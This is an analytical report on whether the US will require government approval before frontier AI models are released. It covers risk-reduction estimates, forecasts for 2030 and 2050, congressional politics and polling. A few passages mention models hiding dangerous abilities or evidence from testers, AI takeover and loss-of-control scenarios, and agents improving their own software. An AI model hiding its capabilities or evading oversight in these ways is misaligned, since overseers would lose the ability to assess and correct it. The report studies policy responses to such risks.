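A drug reviewer knows roughly what harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors already know how to recognise liver damage and what it does to a patient. The reviewer mainly needs to know how often a given dose causes it, which a large enough trial can measure. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harm.

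Nobody can list every way a frontier model might cause a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has. Testers can look only for the first two, and they can also miss variations on known dangers. In one exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams planned a biological attack with and without a language model, and the model made little difference. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon, or another way to use the model.

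One proposal for anticipating more AI disasters is to have one group write detailed scenarios and insurers estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A regulator could use such scenarios to decide what to test, although they would still miss some disasters.

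*An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Carpenter and Ezell, questions the comparison between AI models and drugs. A drug is a fixed product from a known manufacturer, whereas a model is hard to define and several companies may share in building and deploying it. A model's harms can also spread to people who never used it. These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's procedures, but they matter more for some risks than for others. The comparison works fairly well for hacking, which is a familiar danger and which testers can watch a model attempt. It works worst for loss of control, because the model may hide the evidence.

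### What experts expect

Expert judgement is another kind of evidence. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked specialists how much harm they expected from 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

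Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for deaths or serious injuries, and the threshold for financial loss is 100 times the Act's threshold for property damage.

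The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations continued as before and took no further measures against AI risks. In the second, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average estimates for four of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures | Approximate relative fall |
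|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The survey does not show that approval would produce a 44% reduction. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario vague, so one expert may have imagined licences while another imagined better security and compulsory insurance. They did not ask the experts which measures would work. Larger risks also had more room to fall, which could explain some of the pattern.

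The starting figures are probably too high as well. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and in past forecasting tournaments specialists gave extreme events higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. The experts could also count either a million deaths or a financial loss over $100 billion, and the financial threshold is a much lower bar. The relative reductions may be more reliable than the probabilities themselves, because a pessimist's bias affects the estimates both with and without the measures. By that measure, the experts expected all the pragmatic measures together to remove a little under half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, and approval alone would presumably remove less.

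*How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reaches a similar proportion by a different method in a worked example. In the example, outside assessors with an employee's access to each company estimate the risk from its operations over a future period, and the government requires the company to keep that risk below a limit. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover falls from 75% to about 40%, a relative cut of 47%.

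The project chose these numbers for illustration. Its regime is much broader than a release licence because it covers everything a company does with its models, and it depends on competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies. Even with the same assessors, a release licence would miss a takeover that began in the laboratory, which is the project's main concern.

Forecasters at a small workshop in 2023 came closer to the right method by estimating the same outcome with and without a named policy, though it was a different policy from this one. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a median forecast of 90% that AI agents would improve their own software in a self-reinforcing way without limits on models' access to their own programming interfaces, and 67% with them. Only five or six people answered each question on average,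 and the technology has changed enormously since. Somebody could make the same comparison for a specific bill, such as the MONITOR Act, at little expense.

### A rough estimate

Without such forecasts, one can break the problem into four parts and estimate each. The proportional reduction in catastrophic risk is roughly

*reduction = S × D × A × H*

- *S* is the share of the risk that passes through releases the rule covers.
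- *D* is the chance that a review detects the danger in a model that would otherwise cause a catastrophe.
- *A* is the chance that the regulator acts on what it has found.
- *H* is the chance that the action holds, so that the catastrophe doesn't happen later or through another model.

The values below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Case | *S* | *D* | *A* | *H* | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
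| Favourable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 14% |
| Unfavourable | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5% |

In the middle case, each of the four parts of the system has at least an even chance of working, but 86% of the risk remains because those chances must be multiplied together.

The share of risk that arises after release is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because it depends on which dangers people worry about. Someone mainly worried about criminals using chatbots might put it at 0.8, since criminals need a model they can use. The estimate would be much lower for someone worried about loss of control during AI research, because that danger arises before release.

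The detection rate should be the rate for models that would cause catastrophes, which may be harder to catch than the average dangerous model. A regulator that catches 80% of dangerous models in general could catch a much smaller share of those that hide their abilities or have an ability nobody thought to test.

The chance of action depends on the legal form, because officials with doubts can withhold a licence more easily than they can issue a block order. The FAA's hesitation after the first 737 MAX crash shows how a regulator that must intervene to stop something may wait for more proof. If the chance of action is 0.9 under a licence and 0.5 under a block order, with the other values at the middle case, catastrophic risk falls by 16% and 9% respectively. The gap would disappear if officials granted licences whenever the evidence was unclear.

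How long refusing to approve a model protects the public depends mostly on how quickly rivals catch up. For hacking, open-weight models from abroad may do so in about six months, so a refusal prevents a catastrophe only if defenders fix their systems in that time. A refusal can work for longer against a danger that only one company's model poses.

These differences matter more than the average. Suppose misuse accounts for 40% of the total risk, with values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. Loss of control accounts for the other 60%, with values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. Approval would then remove 19% of the first risk and 8% of the second, or about 12% overall. Two people who agree about how the regulator works could still disagree about whether it is worth having if they disagree about how much of the risk comes from misuse.

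The formula also shows which improvements would help most. Extending the middle case to internal use raises *S* from 0.5 to 0.8 and the risk reduction from 14% to 22%. Improving detection by the same amount has the same effect. Making the regulator certain to act raises the reduction only to 17.5%, because officials were already likely to act.

The middle case seems a reasonable guess for an American licence that covers only releases, and the unfavourable case seems more plausible than the favourable one. The favourable case's share of 0.8 would probably require control over internal use or China's cooperation, unless misuse of American models accounts for most of the risk. That case also assumes that approval alone would achieve more than Saeri and colleagues' experts expected from all pragmatic measures together, though a strict licence might go beyond what they considered pragmatic.

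A 14% reduction could still be valuable. If the chance of a catastrophe with a million deaths is 10% over five years, approval lowers it to 8.6%, which saves 14,000 lives on average. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves 140. People who disagree about the starting risk will therefore disagree about approval even if they accept every value in the formula.

### Effects that the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the dangerous models that a regulator stops. Approval could also change what developers, customers and criminals do. The next table shows how much three such changes would matter in the middle case, again using invented sizes.

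| Change | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Developers make covered models 20% less risky before review | 21% |
| False confidence raises the remaining risk from covered models by 10% | 10% |
| Risk from models outside the rule rises by 10% | 9% |
| All three changes | 13% |

Better preparation could be the largest benefit of approval. A company that expects a strict review has reason to strengthen its safeguards before applying, much as drug companies run trials they might otherwise skip. Anthropic trained a new classifier while the government was keeping Fable 5 off the market, which suggests that companies can make changes quickly when a product is held back. But a company may prepare only for the tests it expects, so that its model passes more easily without becoming much safer.

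Approval can also increase risk by creating false confidence. A hospital might drop its own checks because the government has approved a model, as foreign regulators relied on the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX. In the middle case, the remaining risk from covered models would have to rise by 39% to cancel the whole benefit of approval. That seems unlikely, but a smaller increase is plausible.

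Developers may also respond to better safety by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. The starting risk is 75%, taken from the AI Futures Project's example. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies keep their old pace, the risk falls to 63%. But because speed is now less dangerous, each company raises the share of its computing power spent on research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. In Gan's cases with more productive safety research, this response cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

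If approval had the same effect, the middle estimate would fall from 14% to about 10%. The analogy is rough because Gan studies research limits and safety improvements, not approval of releases. A licence could reduce risk more than in the model if it removed the reward for releasing an unsafe product first, or less if officials restricted only one company. When one of Gan's three companies slows to the best common pace by itself, the others slow only partly, and the reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if all three followed the rule.

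A badly timed law could also weaken existing protection. Khan warns that Congress might override state AI laws years before the federal regulator could do its work. Developers would face neither set of rules in the meantime, so the risk could rise at first before falling.

A shift to models outside the rule matters most when the rule covers little of the risk. In the unfavourable case, approval removes 1.5% of the total risk and leaves 80% in models or uses that the regulator never sees. A rise of less than 2% in that uncovered risk would cancel the benefit. Even a few developers could cause such a rise by moving abroad, publishing weights to escape review or keeping their strongest models for internal use.

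## How likely adoption is by 2030 and by 2050

In the United States, a law that lets officials block dangerous models has roughly an even chance of being in force by the end of 2030. A law requiring a licence for every release is much less likely. Forecasters have used similar names for several different outcomes, so their numbers are easy to misread.

### Four outcomes that forecasts confuse

| Outcome | What would count | Position in early December 2026 |
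|---|---|---|
| Informal control | Officials delay or restrict releases without a law written for the purpose | The United States has done this since June |
| Power to block | A statute lets officials stop a release that would otherwise be lawful | The EU has something close to it, and several American bills propose it |
| Statutory licence | No covered model may go on sale until an authority agrees | China has one in practice for public chatbots, and the MONITOR Act proposes one |
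| International regime | States bind themselves to approve models under common rules | None exists |

A licensing requirement can't be more likely than a power to block releases, because a regulator that grants licences can also refuse them. Both might become less likely if the White House came to prefer informal control.

### The expert panel of June 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the most useful forecast. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth wave of its regular survey, the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median AI expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, also gave 50% by 2030.

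Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute decided that this did not meet its terms, because Anthropic had already released both models. GPT-5.6 is a harder case, because before the launch officials asked OpenAI to limit it but issued no order. The institute said it would watch whether this met its terms. If a request is enough, an event that experts gave even odds of happening by 2030 took place within three weeks of the survey.

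Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to justify one. They also cited the EU's power, from August 2026, to ask for a model's withdrawal. Those who expected a late restriction thought that companies' own restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. The events of June favour the first group. But a single improvised restriction would be enough to resolve the forecasting question, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about whether anyone will pass a law.

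### Prediction sites

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asked more directly about a power to block models in *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025). Forecasters estimate the probability that the government will have a "formal veto power on the deployment of frontier AI" before 2028. The combined forecast was 10% in June 2025, with 18 forecasters, and still 10% in November, with 72.

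Another forecasting question is whether the United States will adopt a "federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" before 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) put the forecast at 35% in August 2025, and it was 25% in October. This condition is easier to meet than a veto, because a law could require checks without letting anyone act on the results.

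On the same site, sandman's question *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025) concerns outside testing for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, 49 forecasters put the chance of such a release at 60%. A Chinese release could make the answer yes even if American law required testing, so the forecast doesn't limit how likely an American licence can be.

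All of these figures date from before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Forecasters gave them while the administration was still removing AI rules, and would probably give higher numbers now.

A more recent forecast covers only 2026. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% in July, with 820 forecasters. Under its terms, which Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* copies, a single new safety requirement on a private developer would be enough, such as a duty to report incidents. Trump had already signed the order of 2 June, so the forecasters evidently doubted that a voluntary process would count.

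Forecasts on Manifold, where people bet with play money, have been much higher. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed a 50% chance that the United States would require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028, but only 16% for a regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027. A year later, Manifold's *Will the US require a license* listed 82% for testing and evaluation requirements by 2028. The 50% is very hard to reconcile with the 10% Metaculus gave for a veto two months later, since a government that licenses development can keep a model from reaching the public. People betting play money have little reason to correct a bad estimate, so Metaculus is probably the better guide.

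Forecasters have been right about short deadlines. The final crowd forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* gave a 1% chance that Congress would pass a substantive AI law before 2026, and it passed none. In October 2025, 93 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) gave a 1.9% chance that the US would limit foreigners' access to generative AI services before 2026. It didn't, but it imposed such limits less than six months after the deadline, so a low probability for one year is little guide to the next.

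The workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. About 20 experts and forecasters discussed four possible worlds in 2030. In the story behind one of them, terrorists use a model at the level of GPT-5 to blackmail politicians in several countries in 2026, and the scandal leads to a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. The story assumes that China is at least five years behind. In fact, a Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in general ability in 2026, and the US government restricted a model without such a scandal. The participants meant the story as an aid to thinking, but it shows that a policy forecast can easily depend on a technical assumption that soon proves wrong.

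### Expectations of a global regime

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European specialists in AI policy in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round. One statement in the survey was that treaties or international bodies would have established "robust instruments of global AI governance" by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 28% thought this likely or very likely, 37% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 86% considered it desirable.

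The specialists were even more doubtful that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models "in the next few years". Only 9% rated this likely, and 46% rated it unlikely or very unlikely. Fewer than half thought it desirable.

These percentages are shares of people, so the 28% doesn't mean a 28% chance. The sample is tiny, and the 9% represents only two answers. Even the more popular statement describes something much weaker than joint approval of models, since a treaty on standards and reporting might satisfy it. The agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for AI incidents makes such a treaty a little more plausible, but it adds much less to the plausibility of a regime in which one country could stop another's release.

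### Votes in Congress

In September 2026 the Republican leadership mostly opposed new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that AI companies "can self-police". Trump called the alarm a hoax. Two weeks later the Senate talks stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that a committee could now take up the bill only in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

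By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act. They did not include the senators' bill. All three will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to start again.

Supporters of mandatory approval will have a much friendlier Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the count on the morning after the election gave Democrats as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the party would have to win over at least four Republicans. Hashim expects a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027. He openly favours strong regulation and wrote within hours of the result, so his prediction may be too optimistic.

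Democrats also disagree with one another. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that very different kinds of Democrats won, with little consensus among them. A month before the election, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already described many competing proposals. The party could spend a year choosing between them.

Republicans are more willing to support a power to block models than a licensing requirement. Republicans co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, but not MONITOR. Republican Nathaniel Moran co-sponsors a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Democrats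 who need four Republican senators will probably find them sooner for an emergency power than for a rule requiring approval before every release.

### The president's signature

A bill that passes both houses still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each. Hashim calculates that overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill. Winning that many Republican votes would be very difficult without a disaster. Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

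Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because the president hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. Trump's own statements suggest another reason he might sign one. In the same week that he dismissed the alarm as a hoax, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president and that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies, which his officials have used. He may therefore object less to stopping a model than to a law that tells him when he may do so. He could accept a bill that confirms his discretion and veto one that requires published standards and gives companies a quick appeal. If so, the bills most likely to become law before 2029 would be those with the weakest safeguards against political misuse.

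States could act first. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. Most of the leading American companies have their headquarters there, so if the state gained the power to block releases, it could affect them everywhere. That power would also give companies a reason to ask Congress for a single national rule.

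### What voters want

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute ran the poll closest to this subject, surveying 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. According to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, including 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. However, a "review" could be anything from a report to a licence, and people who support one might still object to the government refusing a release.

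Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports on a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, conducted from 24 to 27 September. In the poll, 91% said establishing guardrails for AI was very or somewhat important, and 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Large majorities nearly always favour safety when the question mentions no drawback.

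*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% wanted to slow AI development to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us." This majority is smaller than those in the other polls, but it is better evidence that people would still be supportive after hearing an argument about competition, because the other polls didn't mention a drawback.

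In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

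Few people vote on the subject, however. AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns in September. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that when a poll let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important for their vote. Politicians who oppose approval therefore risk little for now, but they would risk more after a serious accident, when the same opinions might start to decide votes.

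### Campaign money

The industry's main campaign group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. It had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a promised $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. The group spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

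Groups that favour regulation also spent money. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million, and a group backed by Anthropic gave $3 million to support the Californian legislator Scott Wiener. The industry group still had over $20 million and will probably return in 2028. Its poor result shows that money couldn't make opposition to AI rules popular in 2026. The result is weaker evidence about lobbying, because a company can lobby over one clause of a bill that few voters will read.

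### What a law passed in 2027 would still need

A power to block model releases could take effect almost immediately, as the emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act would, but a licensing system can't operate until an agency has written its rules, hired reviewers and withstood the first lawsuits.

Suppose the president signs a licensing law on 1 April 2027. The agency takes six months to draft its rule and three more to revise it after public comment, and the other steps take as long as Mark counted.

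| Step | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the rule | 6 months | October 2027 |
| First White House review | 90 days | End of December 2027 |
| Public comment | 60 days | End of February 2028 |
| Revise the rule | 3 months | End of May 2028 |
| Second White House review | 90 days | End of August 2028 |
| Clearance to collect information, if it can't overlap with the other steps | 200 days | March 2029 |
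| Lawsuit, if a court suspends the rule meanwhile | 18 months | September 2030 |

In the worst case, a law signed in spring 2027 would lead to its first licence only a few months before the end of 2030. Congress could save a year or more by exempting the agency from some of these steps, or by writing the standard into the statute.

A lawsuit against an authorisation requirement is likely because a large developer can easily afford one, and judges now interpret unclear statutes themselves. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* describes a case in which the Department of Energy regulated motors of one to three horsepower under a law about "small electric motors". The court found the phrase ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Today a judge would decide what "small" meant. A company could make the same argument about "frontier"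 or "safe", so defining such terms precisely in the statute would save time later.

Hiring staff may take as long as writing the rules. An agency might need 48 reviewers for 30 models a year, and they would cost more than CAISI's whole budget. The agency would be hiring from the same small group of specialists as the companies it regulates, and probably couldn't match their pay. The European specialists surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues ranked resources for enforcement first, ahead of the design of the law, when asked what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as technology changed.

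Other governments' timetables vary widely. The EU took about five years to get from the first proposal for its AI Act to enforceable rules on general-purpose models. China approved its first chatbots 16 days after its measures took effect, but its regulator already had a filing system and didn't have to worry about lawsuits from developers such as Baidu.

A new president will also take office on 20 January 2029. If a law passed in 2027, the Trump administration would write most of the rules under it, and could write them slowly or loosely if Trump had signed the law reluctantly. The next administration might then start writing the rules again.

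### An estimate for the end of 2030

As a rough estimate, suppose there is a 35% chance that a law letting officials block a model's release takes effect before January 2029, with Trump's signature or over his veto. If that fails, suppose the next president has a 30% chance of signing one by mid-2030. The chance of a law is then about 55%. If such a law had a 90% chance of giving officials a usable power by the end of 2030, the chance of a working power to block releases would be about 49%.

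Suppose that three in ten of these laws require approval of each release, and that six in ten of those licensing schemes are operating by the end of 2030. The chance of a licensing scheme operating by then would be 10%.

Someone who shares Hashim's optimism might raise the first number from 35% to 60%, which would put the chance of a power to block at 65% and the chance of a licence at 13%. A sceptic might lower the first number to 10%, which would make those chances 33% and 7%. The chance of a licence stays low in both cases because Congress has to pass the less popular kind of law and an agency has to get it running in time.

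An international regime that could refuse a release seems very unlikely by 2030, perhaps 2%. The United States and China would have to negotiate it, ratify it and train inspectors in four years, starting from an agreement to tell each other about accidents.

### How long other industries took

There appears to be no direct forecast of approval by 2050. As a rough substitute, the table takes the interval from each of several other industries and applies it to AI, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

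| Starting point | Mandatory approval in the United States | Interval | Same interval for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | Certificates for aircraft, 1926 | 23 years | 2045 |
| First scheduled airline, 1914 | Certificates for aircraft, 1926 | 12 years | 2034 |
| Aspirin, 1899 | Approval of new drugs, 1962 | 63 years | 2085 |
| First nuclear chain reaction, 1942 | Licences for private reactors, 1954 | 12 years | 2034 |
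| First full-scale American nuclear power station, 1957 | Licences for private reactors, 1954 | Approval came first | Already late |

The predicted date depends almost entirely on what counts as first use. Aviation gives either 2034 or 2045, and nuclear power gives either 2034 or a date before ChatGPT's release. One could also date the first use of AI to the 1950s, when researchers wrote the first AI programs, or to 2026, when models became good enough at hacking to alarm the White House.

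The choice of industries matters even more, because these three are on the list only because they ended up with mandatory approval. Cars would have no date in the last column, since American carmakers still certify their own. Each industry also came to need approval for its own reasons. Nuclear power began as a secret military project, so the government controlled it before any company did, while the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed disasters. Legislators writing rules for AI can copy existing systems, which should make them faster, but they are also regulating a product that companies replace every few months.

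### Prospects for 2050

The history of medicines suggests that a disaster could matter more to adoption than the passage of time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts thought there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62%, which is only roughly valid, gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

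The type of disaster would influence the law. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A cyberattack carried out with a newly released model would strengthen the case for a licence. If a power grid failed because its operator had installed a model badly, Congress might regulate the operator instead.

The panel's median expert gives a 50% chance of at least one restricted release by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. If the chance of no restriction kept halving every four years, the chance of at least one by 2050 would be 98%. Real forecasters would surely be less certain, and one restriction in 24 years would not amount to a permanent system of approval.

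Congress might also adopt a licensing requirement in the 2030s and repeal it after ten years of slow reviews. Governments might ban the most powerful models or run them themselves, leaving no private release to approve. Falling computing needs also suggest that models might become so cheap to train that nobody could enforce a licence.

Estimates for 2050 are little better than guesses because so much is undecided. The US government seems about 75% likely to have a legal power to block releases in force at the end of that year, because the idea already has support in both parties and Congress would have 24 years to pass it. A licence requirement for each release might be 40% likely. There is more than enough time to adopt one, but it would have to be chosen over several alternatives and then remain in force. An international regime that could refuse a release is perhaps 15% likely, and most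 of that probability depends on a disaster serious enough to frighten both the American and Chinese governments.
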